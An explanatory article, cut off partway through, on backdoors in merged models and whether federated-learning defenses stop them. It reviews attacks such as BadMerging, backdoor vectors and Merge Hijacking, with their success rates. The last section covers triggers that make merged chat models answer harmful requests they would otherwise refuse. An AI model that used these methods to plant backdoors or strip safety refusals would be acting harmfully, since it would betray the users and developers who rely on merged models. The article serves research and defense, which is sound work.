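# Backdoors in Merged Models and Whether Federated Learning Defenses Stop Them

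## Model merging, backdoors and federated averaging

Model merging combines the weights of several trained neural networks, position by position, into a single network of the same size. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Merging requires no further training and usually no access to training data. The models often come from strangers who posted them on a public website, and any of these contributors could have trained a backdoor into a model, which is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a photograph. Federated learning, an older technique in which many devices train one model together, has a similar weakness, and researchers in that field have spent nearly a decade on defenses. Whether those defenses work on merged models depends on how merging and federated learning each combine weights.

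### Merging from public repositories

Most of the models available for merging are on Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing models. In its spring report on open-source AI, Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models for 2025, and noted that users increasingly upload altered versions of existing models. Merging is among the least demanding ways to make one. According to *Model Merging* (2026), it runs on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics processor, and can take no more skill than choosing a few coefficients. The same work reports that merges make up roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM leaderboard, a public ranking of open language models.

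The site also holds hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, small add-on sets of weights that people share in place of whole models. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) collected 958 of them, all from ordinary users, for a single base model, Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct. Some had to be discarded because their dimensions did not fit the stated base model, and others because they contained absurdly large or undefined values, so shared adapters can be unusable even when nobody has acted in bad faith.

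*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of Hugging Face downloads go to models at least two rounds of modification away from an original. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which analyzed 1.86 million models and their family trees, found that the pages describing models get shorter in later generations and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. These figures show that people merge models whose training they know little about. They do not show how many merges contain a backdoor planted by someone else, and leaderboard rank does not measure how much a model is used.

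### Task vectors and the merging formula

A merge normally starts from a base model, a large network that some organization has trained on broad data and released. Each contributor fine-tunes it, which means continuing the training for a while on a smaller dataset for a particular task, say reading traffic signs. Fine-tuning shifts the weights, mostly by small amounts. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named the full list of shifts a task vector: the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's weights, entry by entry. With θ_pre for the base weights and θ_i for the weights of contributor i, the task vector is Δθ_i = θ_i − θ_pre, and the merged model is

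θ_merged = θ_pre + Σ λ_i Δθ_i

The sum runs over all contributors, and the merging coefficient λ_i sets how much of contributor i's task vector is added. Adding a single task vector at λ = 1 reproduces that contributor's model exactly, while a contributor with λ = 0 has no effect on the merged model. In *BadMerging*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) use this one formula for all the common merging methods, with every coefficient between 0 and 1.

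Adding weights position by position makes sense only if the weight at each position does roughly the same job in every model, so the models must share an architecture and, in practice, a base model. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random weights, and the average performed badly. When the two networks started from the same weights and trained on different data, the average outperformed both of them on the full training set.

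A toy model with three weights and three contributors is enough to follow the main methods.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| A's model | 1.6 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| B's model | 1.3 | 1.9 | −1.4 |
| C's model | 1.1 | 2.6 | −1.3 |
| A's task vector | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B's task vector | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| C's task vector | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Merged by simple averaging (λ = 1/3) | 1.33 | 2.20 | −0.93 |
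| Merged by task arithmetic (λ = 0.3) | 1.30 | 2.18 | −0.94 |
| Merged by TIES (two largest entries kept, λ = 1) | 1.45 | 2.60 | −0.10 |

**Simple averaging** gives each of n contributors λ = 1/n, so each model has less influence as more are merged. On the third weight, A's increase of 0.9 is mostly cancelled by B and C's combined decrease of 0.7, so the merged weight stays close to the base value.

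**Task arithmetic** also applies one λ to every task vector but does not tie it to n, the number of models. Ilharco and colleagues tuned λ on held-out data and found that values from 0.3 to 0.5 were close to the best in many cases. Zhang and colleagues fix it at 0.3. With three models, that is nearly the same as averaging. With eight, averaging multiplies each task vector by 1/8 while task arithmetic still multiplies it by 0.3, so the merged model is 2.4 times as far from the base. Accuracy depends heavily on λ. In *AdaMerging* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), task arithmetic did best on eight image tasks at λ = 0.3, with 69.1% average accuracy, and a poorly chosen λ could make it less accurate than plain averaging.

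**TIES**, short for "trim, elect sign and merge", is an attempt by Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, to stop the contributors' changes from canceling one another. It has three steps:

1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the entries of largest size (the top 20% by default) and set the others to zero. Yadav and colleagues had found that fine-tuned models performed about as well with the top fifth of their changes as with all of them.
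2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up what remains across the contributors and take the sign of the total. It resembles a majority vote, except that size counts and heads do not.
3. Merge. For each weight, average only the entries that have the elected sign, ignoring zeros. Multiply the result by λ and add it to the base model.

In the toy example, trimming to the two largest entries leaves A with (0.6, 0, 0.9), B with (0.3, 0, −0.4) and C with (0, 0.6, −0.3). B and C both have negative entries for the third weight, but their combined magnitude of 0.7 is smaller than A's 0.9. TIES therefore elects the positive sign and averages only A's entry, so the merged model's third weight is the same as A's, −0.1, and B's and C's changes to it are lost. Under TIES, a contributor's influence can range from none to full strength, depending on the weight.

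Published values of λ for TIES are not directly comparable. Yadav and colleagues recommend λ = 1 when there is no data for tuning, but their last step takes an average, whereas Zhang and colleagues write the method as a sum over contributors and set λ = 0.3.

With those untuned defaults, and a small version of the image model CLIP as the base, TIES reached 72.4% average accuracy in tests by Yadav and colleagues, compared with 65.8% for simple averaging and 60.4% for task arithmetic at λ = 0.4. The separate fine-tuned models, each on its own task, averaged 90.5%. If a defense lowers accuracy a little more, that adds to the already large loss from merging.

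Two other methods compute the coefficients. *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) presents RegMean, which solves a least-squares problem for each linear layer so that the merged layer's outputs stay close to each contributor's. It uses summary statistics that the contributors supply with their weights. AdaMerging learns a coefficient for each task vector, or for each layer of each task vector, by making the merged model's predictions as confident as possible on unlabeled test inputs.

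### Same-task merges, different-task merges and adapters

A same-task merge combines models trained for the same task to produce a more accurate one. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP 72 times on ImageNet, a standard photo-classification dataset, using different training settings. The best single model scored 80.38%. Averaging all 72 gave 79.97%, but a "greedy soup" reached 81.03%. To make the greedy soup, they ranked the models by accuracy on held-out images, went down the list, and kept a model only if adding it to the average did not lower that accuracy. This check would not exclude a backdoored model that performs the task well.

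A different-task merge aims to produce one model with all the contributors' skills. Ilharco and colleagues merged CLIP models specialized for eight tasks, from classifying satellite images to reading house numbers. Merged pairs kept 98.9% of the separate models' accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. They also downloaded six versions of the text model T5 that other people had fine-tuned and shared on Hugging Face, and merged pairs of these kept 96.7%.

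Task vectors are much more alike when models are fine-tuned on the same task than on different tasks. Their similarity is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Zhang and colleagues found an average of only 0.042 between task vectors for different tasks. For models fine-tuned on the same task, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) measured 0.54 to 0.56 in *Backdoor Vectors*. Honest contributors to a same-task merge therefore agree to a fair degree about which way the weights should move, but a defender of a different-task merge has almost no such agreement to compare a contributor against.

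Many contributors to large language models supply an adapter instead of a whole model, usually a low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapter. The base weights stay frozen. For a weight matrix with n_out rows and n_in columns, the contributor trains two thin matrices, B with n_out rows and r columns and A with r rows and n_in columns, and their product is the change to the layer, ΔW = BA. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained values as r(n_in + n_out), with r = 8 and dimensions around 4,096 as typical sizes. For a square matrix of that size, this is 65,536 values instead of 16.8 million. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters on GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model.

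Because the base weights have not changed, the layer's task vector is BA, scaled as the adapter specifies, and the merging formula applies to it unchanged. Averaging the A matrices and the B matrices separately is a different operation, because the product of the two averages includes terms that multiply one contributor's B by another's A.

### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

A model with a backdoor behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger. In image experiments the trigger is usually a patch, which replaces the pixels marked by a mask with the attacker's pattern. Pawlak and colleagues used patches covering 1% of the image. In text the trigger can be a word or phrase. The attacker also picks a target class, which the model should output whenever the trigger is present. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a traffic-sign classifier labels a 120 km/h speed-limit sign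 as a stop sign when the patch is on it.

Clean accuracy is a backdoored model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, so if 930 of 1,000 patched signs are classified as "stop", the rate is 93%. An attacker needs a high success rate and also high clean accuracy, because people are unlikely to merge a model that performs badly on ordinary inputs. Pawlak and colleagues therefore compare a merge containing one backdoored model with a merge of only models without backdoors. They call an attack successful when the first merge has a high attack success rate and about the same clean accuracy as the second.

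An attack success rate means little without a baseline. Even a clean model misclassifies some patched images as the target class, and a defense cannot be expected to push the rate below that level. Every paper on the subject reports this rate, which researchers can calculate because they planted the trigger themselves. Someone deciding whether to merge a downloaded model cannot calculate it, because they do not know the trigger or whether there is one.

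### Who knows what

Most research on backdoors in merged models follows the threat model, the set of assumptions about attacker and defender, that Zhang and colleagues laid out. One malicious contributor supplies one model. The attacker can download the base model and has data for one task, but cannot see the other models, the merging method or the coefficients. Most ordinary backdoors weaken when a small coefficient shrinks the task vector that carries them, though some attackers design theirs to survive. Zhang and colleagues describe two settings. In the first, the attacker advertises a highly accurate model on a public site and waits for others to download it. In the second, several companies pool models trained on private data for a joint project, and one of them supplies a backdoored model.

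An attacker can target a class from another contributor's task. CLIP classifies a picture by matching it to written class names, and contributors normally don't change the part of the model that processes those names. An attacker who supplies a model for everyday objects can therefore choose "stop sign" as the target class, even though only another contributor's traffic-sign model was meant to handle it.

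The defender merges the models, so it chooses the merging method and coefficients and can inspect every weight. Pawlak and colleagues assume the defender has no access to the contributors' training data or methods and does not know whether any model has a backdoor.

Not every study keeps to these terms. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) merges six models, two of them backdoored. It describes a defender who has only the models, but its defense also needs unlabeled test images for each task. Such requirements determine whether someone who has only downloaded models can use a defense.

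### Federated averaging and Byzantine contributors

Federated learning grew out of a different problem. Phones hold data that would help train a model, such as what people type, and that data is often too private to upload. McMahan and colleagues proposed leaving it where it is. One round of their method, federated averaging, goes as follows:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients (the phones) and sends them the current model, w_t.
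2. Each client k trains that model on its own n_k examples, which gives new weights w_k.
3. The clients send their weights back, and the server averages them, counting each client in proportion to its data.

With n for the total number of examples those clients hold, the new model is

w_{t+1} = Σ (n_k / n) w_k

and the next round begins from it. Clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples get shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

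Because the shares add up to 1, the same formula can be written as w_{t+1} = w_t + Σ (n_k / n)(w_k − w_t). This is the merging formula, with the current model as the base, each client's update as a task vector and n_k/n as the coefficient. Jin and colleagues therefore call merging an extreme case of federated learning, with a single round. The rounds matter a good deal to a defender, because a client receives the latest shared model each time it takes part and can adjust an attack as training goes on. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats an attacker who can inspect some version of the shared model as the usual case.

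The defenses from this field mostly assume "Byzantine" contributors. In distributed computing, a Byzantine machine is one that may behave in any way, through fault or malice. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term to the training of models across many machines. In that paper, a Byzantine worker can send any list of numbers, knows the server's formula and everyone else's contribution, and can conspire with other Byzantine workers.

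Blanchard and colleagues proved that no fixed weighted sum is safe against such an opponent, even with a single attacker. Suppose the server averages three vectors, the two honest ones add up to S, and the attacker wants the average to be U. The attacker can get exactly U by sending 3U − S. The proof also covers simple averaging and task arithmetic, since both are fixed weighted sums, but the attack requires knowing S and the coefficients, and a malicious contributor to a merge knows neither. Blanchard and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with Krum, a robust aggregation rule that picks the one vector closest to most of its neighbors.

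## Why averaging removes most backdoors and leaves some

When a contributor trains a backdoor into a model, the backdoor is part of that contributor's task vector. Merging multiplies this vector by a coefficient, λ, before adding it. In an average of ten models, λ is 0.1, so merging removes nine tenths of the malicious change.

The attack success rate does not fall in proportion to λ, because a classifier outputs whichever class scores highest. Suppose a trigger at full strength adds 10 points to the target class's score, and the correct class normally leads by 4. If the boost shrinks in proportion to λ, it is 5 points at λ = 0.5, and the attack still works. At λ = 0.3 it is 3 points, and the attack fails. Real networks are not this simple, and the lead varies between inputs, so the success rate falls gradually as λ shrinks instead of dropping at a single value. Because of this weakening,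 or dilution, some researchers have recommended merging as a defense.

### Merging as a cure

*Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) proposes that someone who distrusts a downloaded model average it with a few others for the same task. They don't need to know the trigger, or even whether there is one. The other models may also have backdoors, as long as their triggers are different.

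The main test used BERT, a small language model, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative. Arora and colleagues trained five backdoored versions, each with a different kind of trigger meant to make the model call a review negative. The triggers were rare words, an inserted sentence, a particular sentence structure, a set of synonym swaps, and ordinary words that already tend to appear in negative reviews. The last three are harder for a reader to notice. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

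| Trigger | Backdoored model alone | Averaged with one clean model (λ = 1/2) | All five backdoored models averaged (λ = 1/5) | All five plus one clean model (λ = 1/6) | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Synonym swaps | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
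| Words typical of the target class | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

Averaging five backdoored models, without any clean model, produces a less vulnerable model than averaging one backdoored model with one clean model. Each trigger was in the training data of only one of the five models, so the other four behave like clean models on inputs that contain it. The six-model average had a clean accuracy of 93.0%, slightly higher than any of the backdoored models alone, which is why Arora and colleagues call the protection free.

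The last column gives the baseline, which is the success rate on a clean model. Across the five triggers, the model made by averaging six models had a mean success rate of 23.1%, against 18.4% for a clean model, so little of the backdoors' effect remained. The other three datasets had different baselines. For classifying news stories, merging cut the rate from 91.0% to 2.8%, close to the clean model's 2.1%. For spotting offensive language, merging cut the rate only to 50.5%, but the clean model's rate was already 42.4%. The largest gap above the baseline was on a task about whether a sentence answers a question, where the rate was 26.5% for the merged model and 15.4% for a clean one.

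The choice of merging formula hardly mattered. On film reviews, TIES gave a mean of 22.8% and simple averaging gave 23.1%. Only one of the four other defenses, a filter for suspicious inputs called DAN, ever had a lower mean than merging. It did so on two of the four datasets, but Arora and colleagues point out that it needs to know in advance exactly how many inputs contain a trigger.

Averaging is much less reliable at removing a backdoor when it uses only one other model. Arora and colleagues averaged the backdoored film-review models with clean models trained on other collections of reviews. With a model trained on IMDB film reviews, the inserted sentence still triggered the backdoor 99.4% of the time. With one trained on Amazon product reviews, it did so 23.9% of the time, although λ was 1/2 in both cases. So λ alone does not determine whether the backdoor survives, and a defender cannot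 tell in advance how well averaging with a particular downloaded model will work. Averaging with both of these models and a third, trained on Yelp reviews, lowered the rate to 5.1%.

How long the attacker trains also matters. When the backdoored model made nine passes through its training data and the clean model made three, the success rate after averaging was 67.3%, well above the other combinations. Longer training probably moves the weights further from the base model, which makes the malicious task vector large even after it is halved. The attacker therefore controls the size of the vector that the defender's λ multiplies. When Arora and colleagues averaged six models, differences in training length mattered much less, and success rates stayed close to a clean model's across 200 random combinations.

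However, all five backdoors that Arora and colleagues tested were designed for a model that people would use without merging it.

### The path between λ = 0 and λ = 1

Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of attack, ordinary ones and one they designed to survive merging, which they named BadMerging. They merged six models fine-tuned from the small version of CLIP. The attacker's model sorted pictures of everyday things into the 100 classes of a dataset called CIFAR100, and the other five handled cars, scenes, satellite images, traffic signs and pets. The trigger was a patch covering 1% of the picture. These are the success rates in percent:

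| Attack | Before merging | Task arithmetic (λ = 0.3) | TIES | RegMean | AdaMerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 4.99 | 1.98 | 1.20 | 3.77 |
| TrojanNN | 100 | 8.36 | 2.41 | 1.62 | 5.53 |
| Dynamic Backdoor | 100 | 20.88 | 12.89 | 5.44 | 28.29 |
| BadMerging | 100 | 98.14 | 99.26 | 96.71 | 99.48 |

BadNets, the classic attack, uses a fixed pattern as its trigger. Dilution nearly eliminated this backdoor, as well as the ones in film-review models. Dynamic Backdoor adjusts its trigger during training and kept about a fifth of its strength under task arithmetic. BadMerging kept almost all of its strength and barely changed clean accuracy, which averaged 76.39% over the six tasks, compared with 76.51% for a merge of six clean models.

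To explain the difference, Zhang and colleagues examined CLIP's image half, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called features. Contributors fine-tune only this half, so the prediction depends on the picture's features. Zhang and colleagues varied the attacker's coefficient from 0 to 1 and, at each step, plotted the features of pictures with a trigger.

At λ = 0 the features of the triggered pictures were scattered according to what the pictures showed. As λ increased, the features moved gradually, and at λ = 1 they all sat in one tight cluster inside the region that CLIP assigns to the target class. An ordinary attacker ensures only that the features reach this region at λ = 1. At λ = 0.3 the features of most pictures have not moved far enough to enter it, so the model classifies those pictures by their content.

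A backdoor can survive any coefficient if the whole path lies inside the target region, which requires three things:

- The trigger has to work at λ = 1, where the malicious task vector has its full effect.
- It has to work at λ = 0, where the merged model contains nothing from the attacker.
- It has to work at the values in between. The target region has a curved boundary, so a path can start and end inside it and still leave it on the way. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a picture whose features are inside at both ends and outside at λ = 0.3.

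The attacker cannot see the other contributors' models, but can use the base model, which anyone can download, to meet the condition at λ = 0. The base model is a good substitute for the unseen merge because task vectors for different tasks are almost at right angles to one another, so the other five have little effect on how the merged model handles the attacker's pictures. When Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker the other contributors' real task vectors, the success rate rose only from 98.14% to 100%. Keeping the list of contributors secret therefore does little to stop the attack.

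Neither half of the attack was enough alone. Under task arithmetic, combining a trigger that worked on the base model with a contributor's model that had no backdoor succeeded on 18.2% of inputs. Training for the values in between with an ordinary trigger succeeded on 21.76%.

Merging more tasks weakened BadMerging only slightly. Its success rate was 100% with two tasks, 99.89% with four, 98.14% with six and 92.52% with eight. Task arithmetic keeps λ at 0.3 however many models are merged, so the decline comes from interference by the other task vectors rather than from a smaller coefficient. With the same six tasks and a larger version of CLIP, the rate fell to 94.53%. One malicious model can also hold many backdoors. With fifteen pairs of triggers and target classes, the average success rate was still 96.5%. The detectors Zhang and colleagues tried flagged neither the merged model nor the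 attacker's own.

### Targets in other contributors' tasks

In the experiments so far, the target class came from the attacker's own task. To make the same CIFAR100 model target a class from someone else's task, the attacker needs the name of the class and a few pictures of it, but does not need to know the other classes or which models will be merged.

Zhang and colleagues chose one target from each of the five other tasks and used a slightly larger patch, covering 1.5% of the picture. Under task arithmetic, the patch made the merged model label traffic signs as "stop sign" 99.06% of the time, satellite images as "forest" 99.96% of the time, and cars as "Acura RL" 96.28% of the time. The lowest rate across all five targets and five merging methods was 89.21%. BadNets reached 1.41% when aimed at the same car.

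Cars and traffic signs were somewhat harder to attack. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to classes that closely resemble one another, such as speed-limit signs for 80 and 120 km/h. The backdoor also worked when they mixed the target class, "Acura RL", with randomly chosen classes from other datasets. They built four new tasks this way, and the success rate was between 95.77% and 97.55% in each. A defender who distrusts the everyday-objects model therefore cannot contain the risk by using the merged model only for traffic signs.

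### A weakness in the base model

Zhang and colleagues ran a control that helps defenders see where the problem lies. They tested their trigger for CIFAR100 pictures on a merge of the five other models, without the attacker's model. CLIP can still classify CIFAR100 pictures in this merge because it only has to match them to written class names. The first row below gives the results in percent. The second row is for a merge that includes a CIFAR100 model from the contributor with no backdoor trained in, and the third is for the full attack.

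| Contributor's CIFAR100 model | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | AdaMerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 96.44 | 98.25 | 95.88 | 97.16 |
| No backdoor | 18.2 | 52.27 | 42.17 | 23.22 |
| Backdoored | 98.14 | 99.26 | 96.71 | 99.48 |

The trigger works on 96.44% of pictures in a merge to which the attacker contributed nothing. It exploits a weakness that was already in the base model, and adding five task vectors for unrelated tasks doesn't remove that weakness. Fine-tuning on CIFAR100 without a backdoor repairs it, and the model fine-tuned this way for the second row was fooled on only 0.45% of triggered pictures when used alone. Adding that model's task vector to the merge, scaled by 0.3, cut the success rate from 96.44% to 18.2%.

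The backdoored model is harmful largely because it doesn't make this repair. Like a clean model, it improves accuracy on CIFAR100, but it leaves the weakness in place. Under TIES and RegMean, even an honest contributor's model made only about half the repair. Zhang and colleagues explain that these two methods produce merged models closer to the base model, where the trigger is strongest.

Lowering the suspect model's λ toward zero therefore removes a BadNets backdoor, but with BadMerging it moves the merged model back toward a state in which the trigger works 96% of the time. Discarding the BadMerging model has the same effect if the defender still uses the merged model for the attacked task. Judging by the table, adding a clean model for that task would probably help more than removing the malicious one, although Zhang and colleagues did not test a different-task merge that contained both.

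The malicious weights contributed much more when the target, "Acura RL", belonged to another contributor's task. The trigger alone succeeded on 61.08% of car pictures under task arithmetic, because the merge already included an honest contributor's car model that partly repaired the weakness. Adding the attacker's model raised the rate to 96.28%.

### Backdoor vectors and inherent triggers

Pawlak and colleagues distinguish between inherent and injected triggers. The attacker optimizes an inherent trigger against the base model to exploit a weakness already there. An injected trigger is a fixed pattern, such as a white square, that has no special effect on a model until someone trains the model to respond to it. BadMerging uses inherent triggers and BadNets uses injected ones.

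They also proposed a way of separating the malicious part of a model from the useful part. Fine-tune one model for a task with a backdoor and another for the same task without one, and subtract:

BV = θ_backdoored − θ_clean

The result is a backdoor vector. The base weights cancel out, so a malicious task vector is the sum of a clean task vector and a backdoor vector, and merging it with coefficient λ adds

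λ Δθ_backdoored = λ Δθ_clean + λ BV

to the base model. The first term is what an honest contributor would have added. With an injected trigger, the attack depends entirely on the second term, and a small λ starves it. With an inherent trigger, the base model is already vulnerable, the first term tends to repair it, and the second term only has to undo the repair.

Researchers can compute a backdoor vector because they can make both the backdoored model and its clean counterpart. A defender cannot do this for a downloaded model, because no clean counterpart exists. When Pawlak and colleagues added increasing multiples of a backdoor vector to a clean model, the attack success rate rose steeply while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed about the same. High accuracy on ordinary inputs is therefore not evidence that a backdoor is weak.

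Pawlak and colleagues then tested triggers on merges of only clean models. Injected triggers did nothing, but inherent triggers worked. In same-task merges, the inherent triggers weakened as more models were added, because every added model had learned the attacked task properly. This did not happen in different-task merges, a less encouraging result than the 18.2% that Zhang and colleagues measured with a clean CIFAR100 model. One possible reason is that Pawlak and colleagues used λ = 0.2 for their six-model merges, while Zhang and colleagues used 0.3, and a smaller coefficient also shrinks the repair.

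Backdoor vectors from inherent triggers also resemble one another, with cosine similarities of 0.60 to 0.72 depending on the dataset, compared with 0.39 to 0.47 for those from BadNets. Even ordinary task vectors for the same task are less alike than backdoor vectors from inherent triggers. Adding a second backdoor vector to a model strengthened the first attack, especially if the two vectors differed only in the position of the patch or in the random numbers used to create them. The effect was weaker across different target classes and tasks.

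The claim that backdoored models dilute a backdoor as well as clean ones may not hold when the backdoors resemble one another. The five film-review backdoors had unrelated triggers, so each model diluted the others. Malicious contributors who aim inherent triggers at the same class could instead reinforce one another. Pawlak and colleagues also use this resemblance in a defense that subtracts a known backdoor vector from the merge.

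### Same-task merges offer more protection, but not reliably

If clean models for the attacked task repair the weakness, a same-task merge should be the hardest kind to attack. Pawlak and colleagues tested this on CIFAR100 and ImageNet100 (100 classes from the ImageNet photo collection) by merging ten models fine-tuned for one task, nine of them clean, at λ = 0.1. Success rates are percentages averaged over five target classes.

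| Attack | CIFAR100 | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| BadNets, strengthened | 12.2 | 29.5 |
| BadMerging | 27.3 | 84.0 |
| BadMerging, strengthened | 97.2 | 99.99 |

On CIFAR100, the nine clean models reduced BadMerging's success rate to 27.3%. A smaller experiment shows that the small coefficient was not the only cause. With six models and λ = 0.2 throughout, BadMerging succeeded 99.92% of the time when the five clean models had other tasks, and 34.94% of the time when they shared the attacker's task. But on ImageNet100, the rates were 99.89% and 96.95%, so five clean models for the same task gave almost no protection. Pawlak and colleagues do not explain this large difference between the datasets.

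Zhang and colleagues found no such protection on CIFAR100 either. In their same-task merges, BadMerging's success rate stayed above 90% however many models they averaged, while the success rates of older attacks quickly fell to zero. The two groups trained their models differently. The result also depends heavily on the target class, so the 27.3% figure has a standard deviation of about 12 points. A defender who does not know the attacker's target class should plan for the higher figures.

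The type of network also matters. On the larger version of CLIP, BadMerging's success rate fell to 0.1% on CIFAR100 and 0.27% on ImageNet100 in the ten-model test. Pawlak and colleagues suspect that a strong trigger is harder to find because the larger model cuts pictures into smaller pieces. But Zhang and colleagues measured a 94.53% success rate on the same network when the merged models were trained for different tasks.

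The rows marked "strengthened" come from a method that combines several backdoor vectors into one more resistant vector before the attacker uploads a single model. It raised BadMerging's success rate to nearly 100% on both datasets. It also worked for BadNets, which had failed in every earlier test of merged image models. Strengthened BadNets reached 12.2% and 29.5% in the ten-model merge. With six models and λ = 0.2, it reached 100% on both datasets, in both same-task and different-task merges. A backdoor can therefore survive without a weakness in the base model, although such a weakness helps the attacker.

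The strengthened attack slightly reduced clean accuracy. In the six-model merges with CIFAR100, accuracy fell from 89.43% to 88.93% for the same-task merge and from 66.93% to 65.66% for the different-task merge. A defender who has only the suspect models can't detect this loss, because that requires a clean version of the same merge for comparison.

### Persistence and spread to clean tasks

Yang and colleagues, whose study merged six image models of which two were backdoored, describe two effects. In backdoor succession, a backdoor that was in one contributor's model persists in the merged model. In backdoor transfer, a task becomes easier to attack although the contributor who supplied the model for it was honest. (Pawlak and colleagues use "backdoor transfer" for something else, the strengthening of one backdoor by another.)

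Both malicious models classified satellite images, and the attack, TrojViT, was designed for this type of network. On EuroSAT, one of the two satellite datasets, the attack's success rate was 100% both before merging and after merging with task arithmetic. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, 36% of triggered pictures fooled an honest contributor's model when it was used alone, and 73% fooled the merged model. Yang and colleagues suggest that all the tasks rely on some of the same weights, so a backdoor in those weights affects every task.

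These figures compare a merged model with separate models, and merging itself does harm. Clean accuracy on SVHN fell from 96% to 68% in the same merge, and a model that makes many mistakes on ordinary pictures may also be easier to mislead with a patch. Merging six clean models would separate this effect from that of the backdoors, but Yang and colleagues did not report such a merge. They did repeat the experiment with backdoors in different models, and the results for simple averaging help separate the two effects. The table gives attack success rates in percent for three of the six tasks, and an asterisk means that the model for that task was itself backdoored.

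| Backdoored models in the merge | EuroSAT (satellite images) | SVHN (house numbers) | DTD (textures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merge, separate clean models | 24.4 | 36.2 | 22.8 |
| Both satellite models | 100.0* | 73.2 | 26.1 |
| Textures | 83.6 | 72.0 | 72.4* |
| House numbers and textures | 83.5 | 92.9* | 73.6* |
| Handwritten digits and cars | 85.6 | 89.4 | 23.6 |

The texture backdoor is the clearest case of one surviving merging. The attack success rate after merging was about 25% when the texture model was clean and above 72% when it was backdoored. The backdoor survived even a merging coefficient of one sixth. The 100% rate on EuroSAT is weaker evidence, because the rate was already about 84% when the EuroSAT model was clean, so most of that vulnerability did not come from the malicious EuroSAT model.

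The figures for transfer need a similar correction. The attack success rate on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, was 72% or 73% whether the backdoors were in the two satellite models or in the texture model. If the backdoors were spreading to SVHN, two malicious satellite models and one malicious texture model would be unlikely to have the same effect. A simpler explanation is that merging damaged the model's performance on SVHN. This also fits the result for the layer-by-layer version of AdaMerging, which kept SVHN accuracy at 92% and had a success rate of 38%, close to that of the separate clean model.

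The last row is better evidence that backdoors spread. With malicious models for handwritten digits and cars in the merge, the rate for house numbers rose to 89%, about 16 points higher than with the satellite or texture backdoors. Recognizing handwritten digits and recognizing house numbers are similar tasks, and their models plausibly depend on many of the same weights. Yang and colleagues designed Defense-Aware Merging to counter both succession and transfer.

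## Backdoors in merged language models and adapters

Most of the attacks described so far made an image classifier choose the wrong label. A language model writes text, so a backdoor in one can do other kinds of damage. In several of the studies below, the trigger is a phrase that makes a chat model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack success rate in these studies is the share of harmful requests the model answers when they contain the trigger.

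This rate depends on what researchers count as an answer. A common method is to count a response as a success if it contains no phrases such as "I cannot", even if it would be useless to a criminal. The baseline is how often the model answers the same requests without the trigger. If the model answers them with or without the trigger, it is unsafe, but the trigger is not the cause.

### A malicious language model

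*Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presented the first backdoor attack on merges of large language models. It needs only one malicious contributor, who publishes one model and knows nothing about the other models. The attacker isolates the weight changes that carry the backdoor and makes them strong enough to survive merging. Yuan and colleagues report that the attack worked across different models, merging methods and tasks, and in merges with real-world models. It survived three defenses: rewording the prompts, a filter called CleanGen that runs during text generation, and fine-pruning, which removes part of the network and retrains the rest.

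The original attack makes the model give a fixed output, such as a wrong label. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models*, adapted it to make chat models answer harmful requests. They merged the backdoored model with one or two models without backdoors at λ = 1, using task arithmetic, TIES and DARE, which drops some entries from each task vector and enlarges the rest to compensate. The table gives the attack's success rates in percent with the trigger present.

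| Base model | Honest models in the merge | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 93.3 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 6.7 | 91.7 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 82.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 0.8 | 91.7 | 0.0 |

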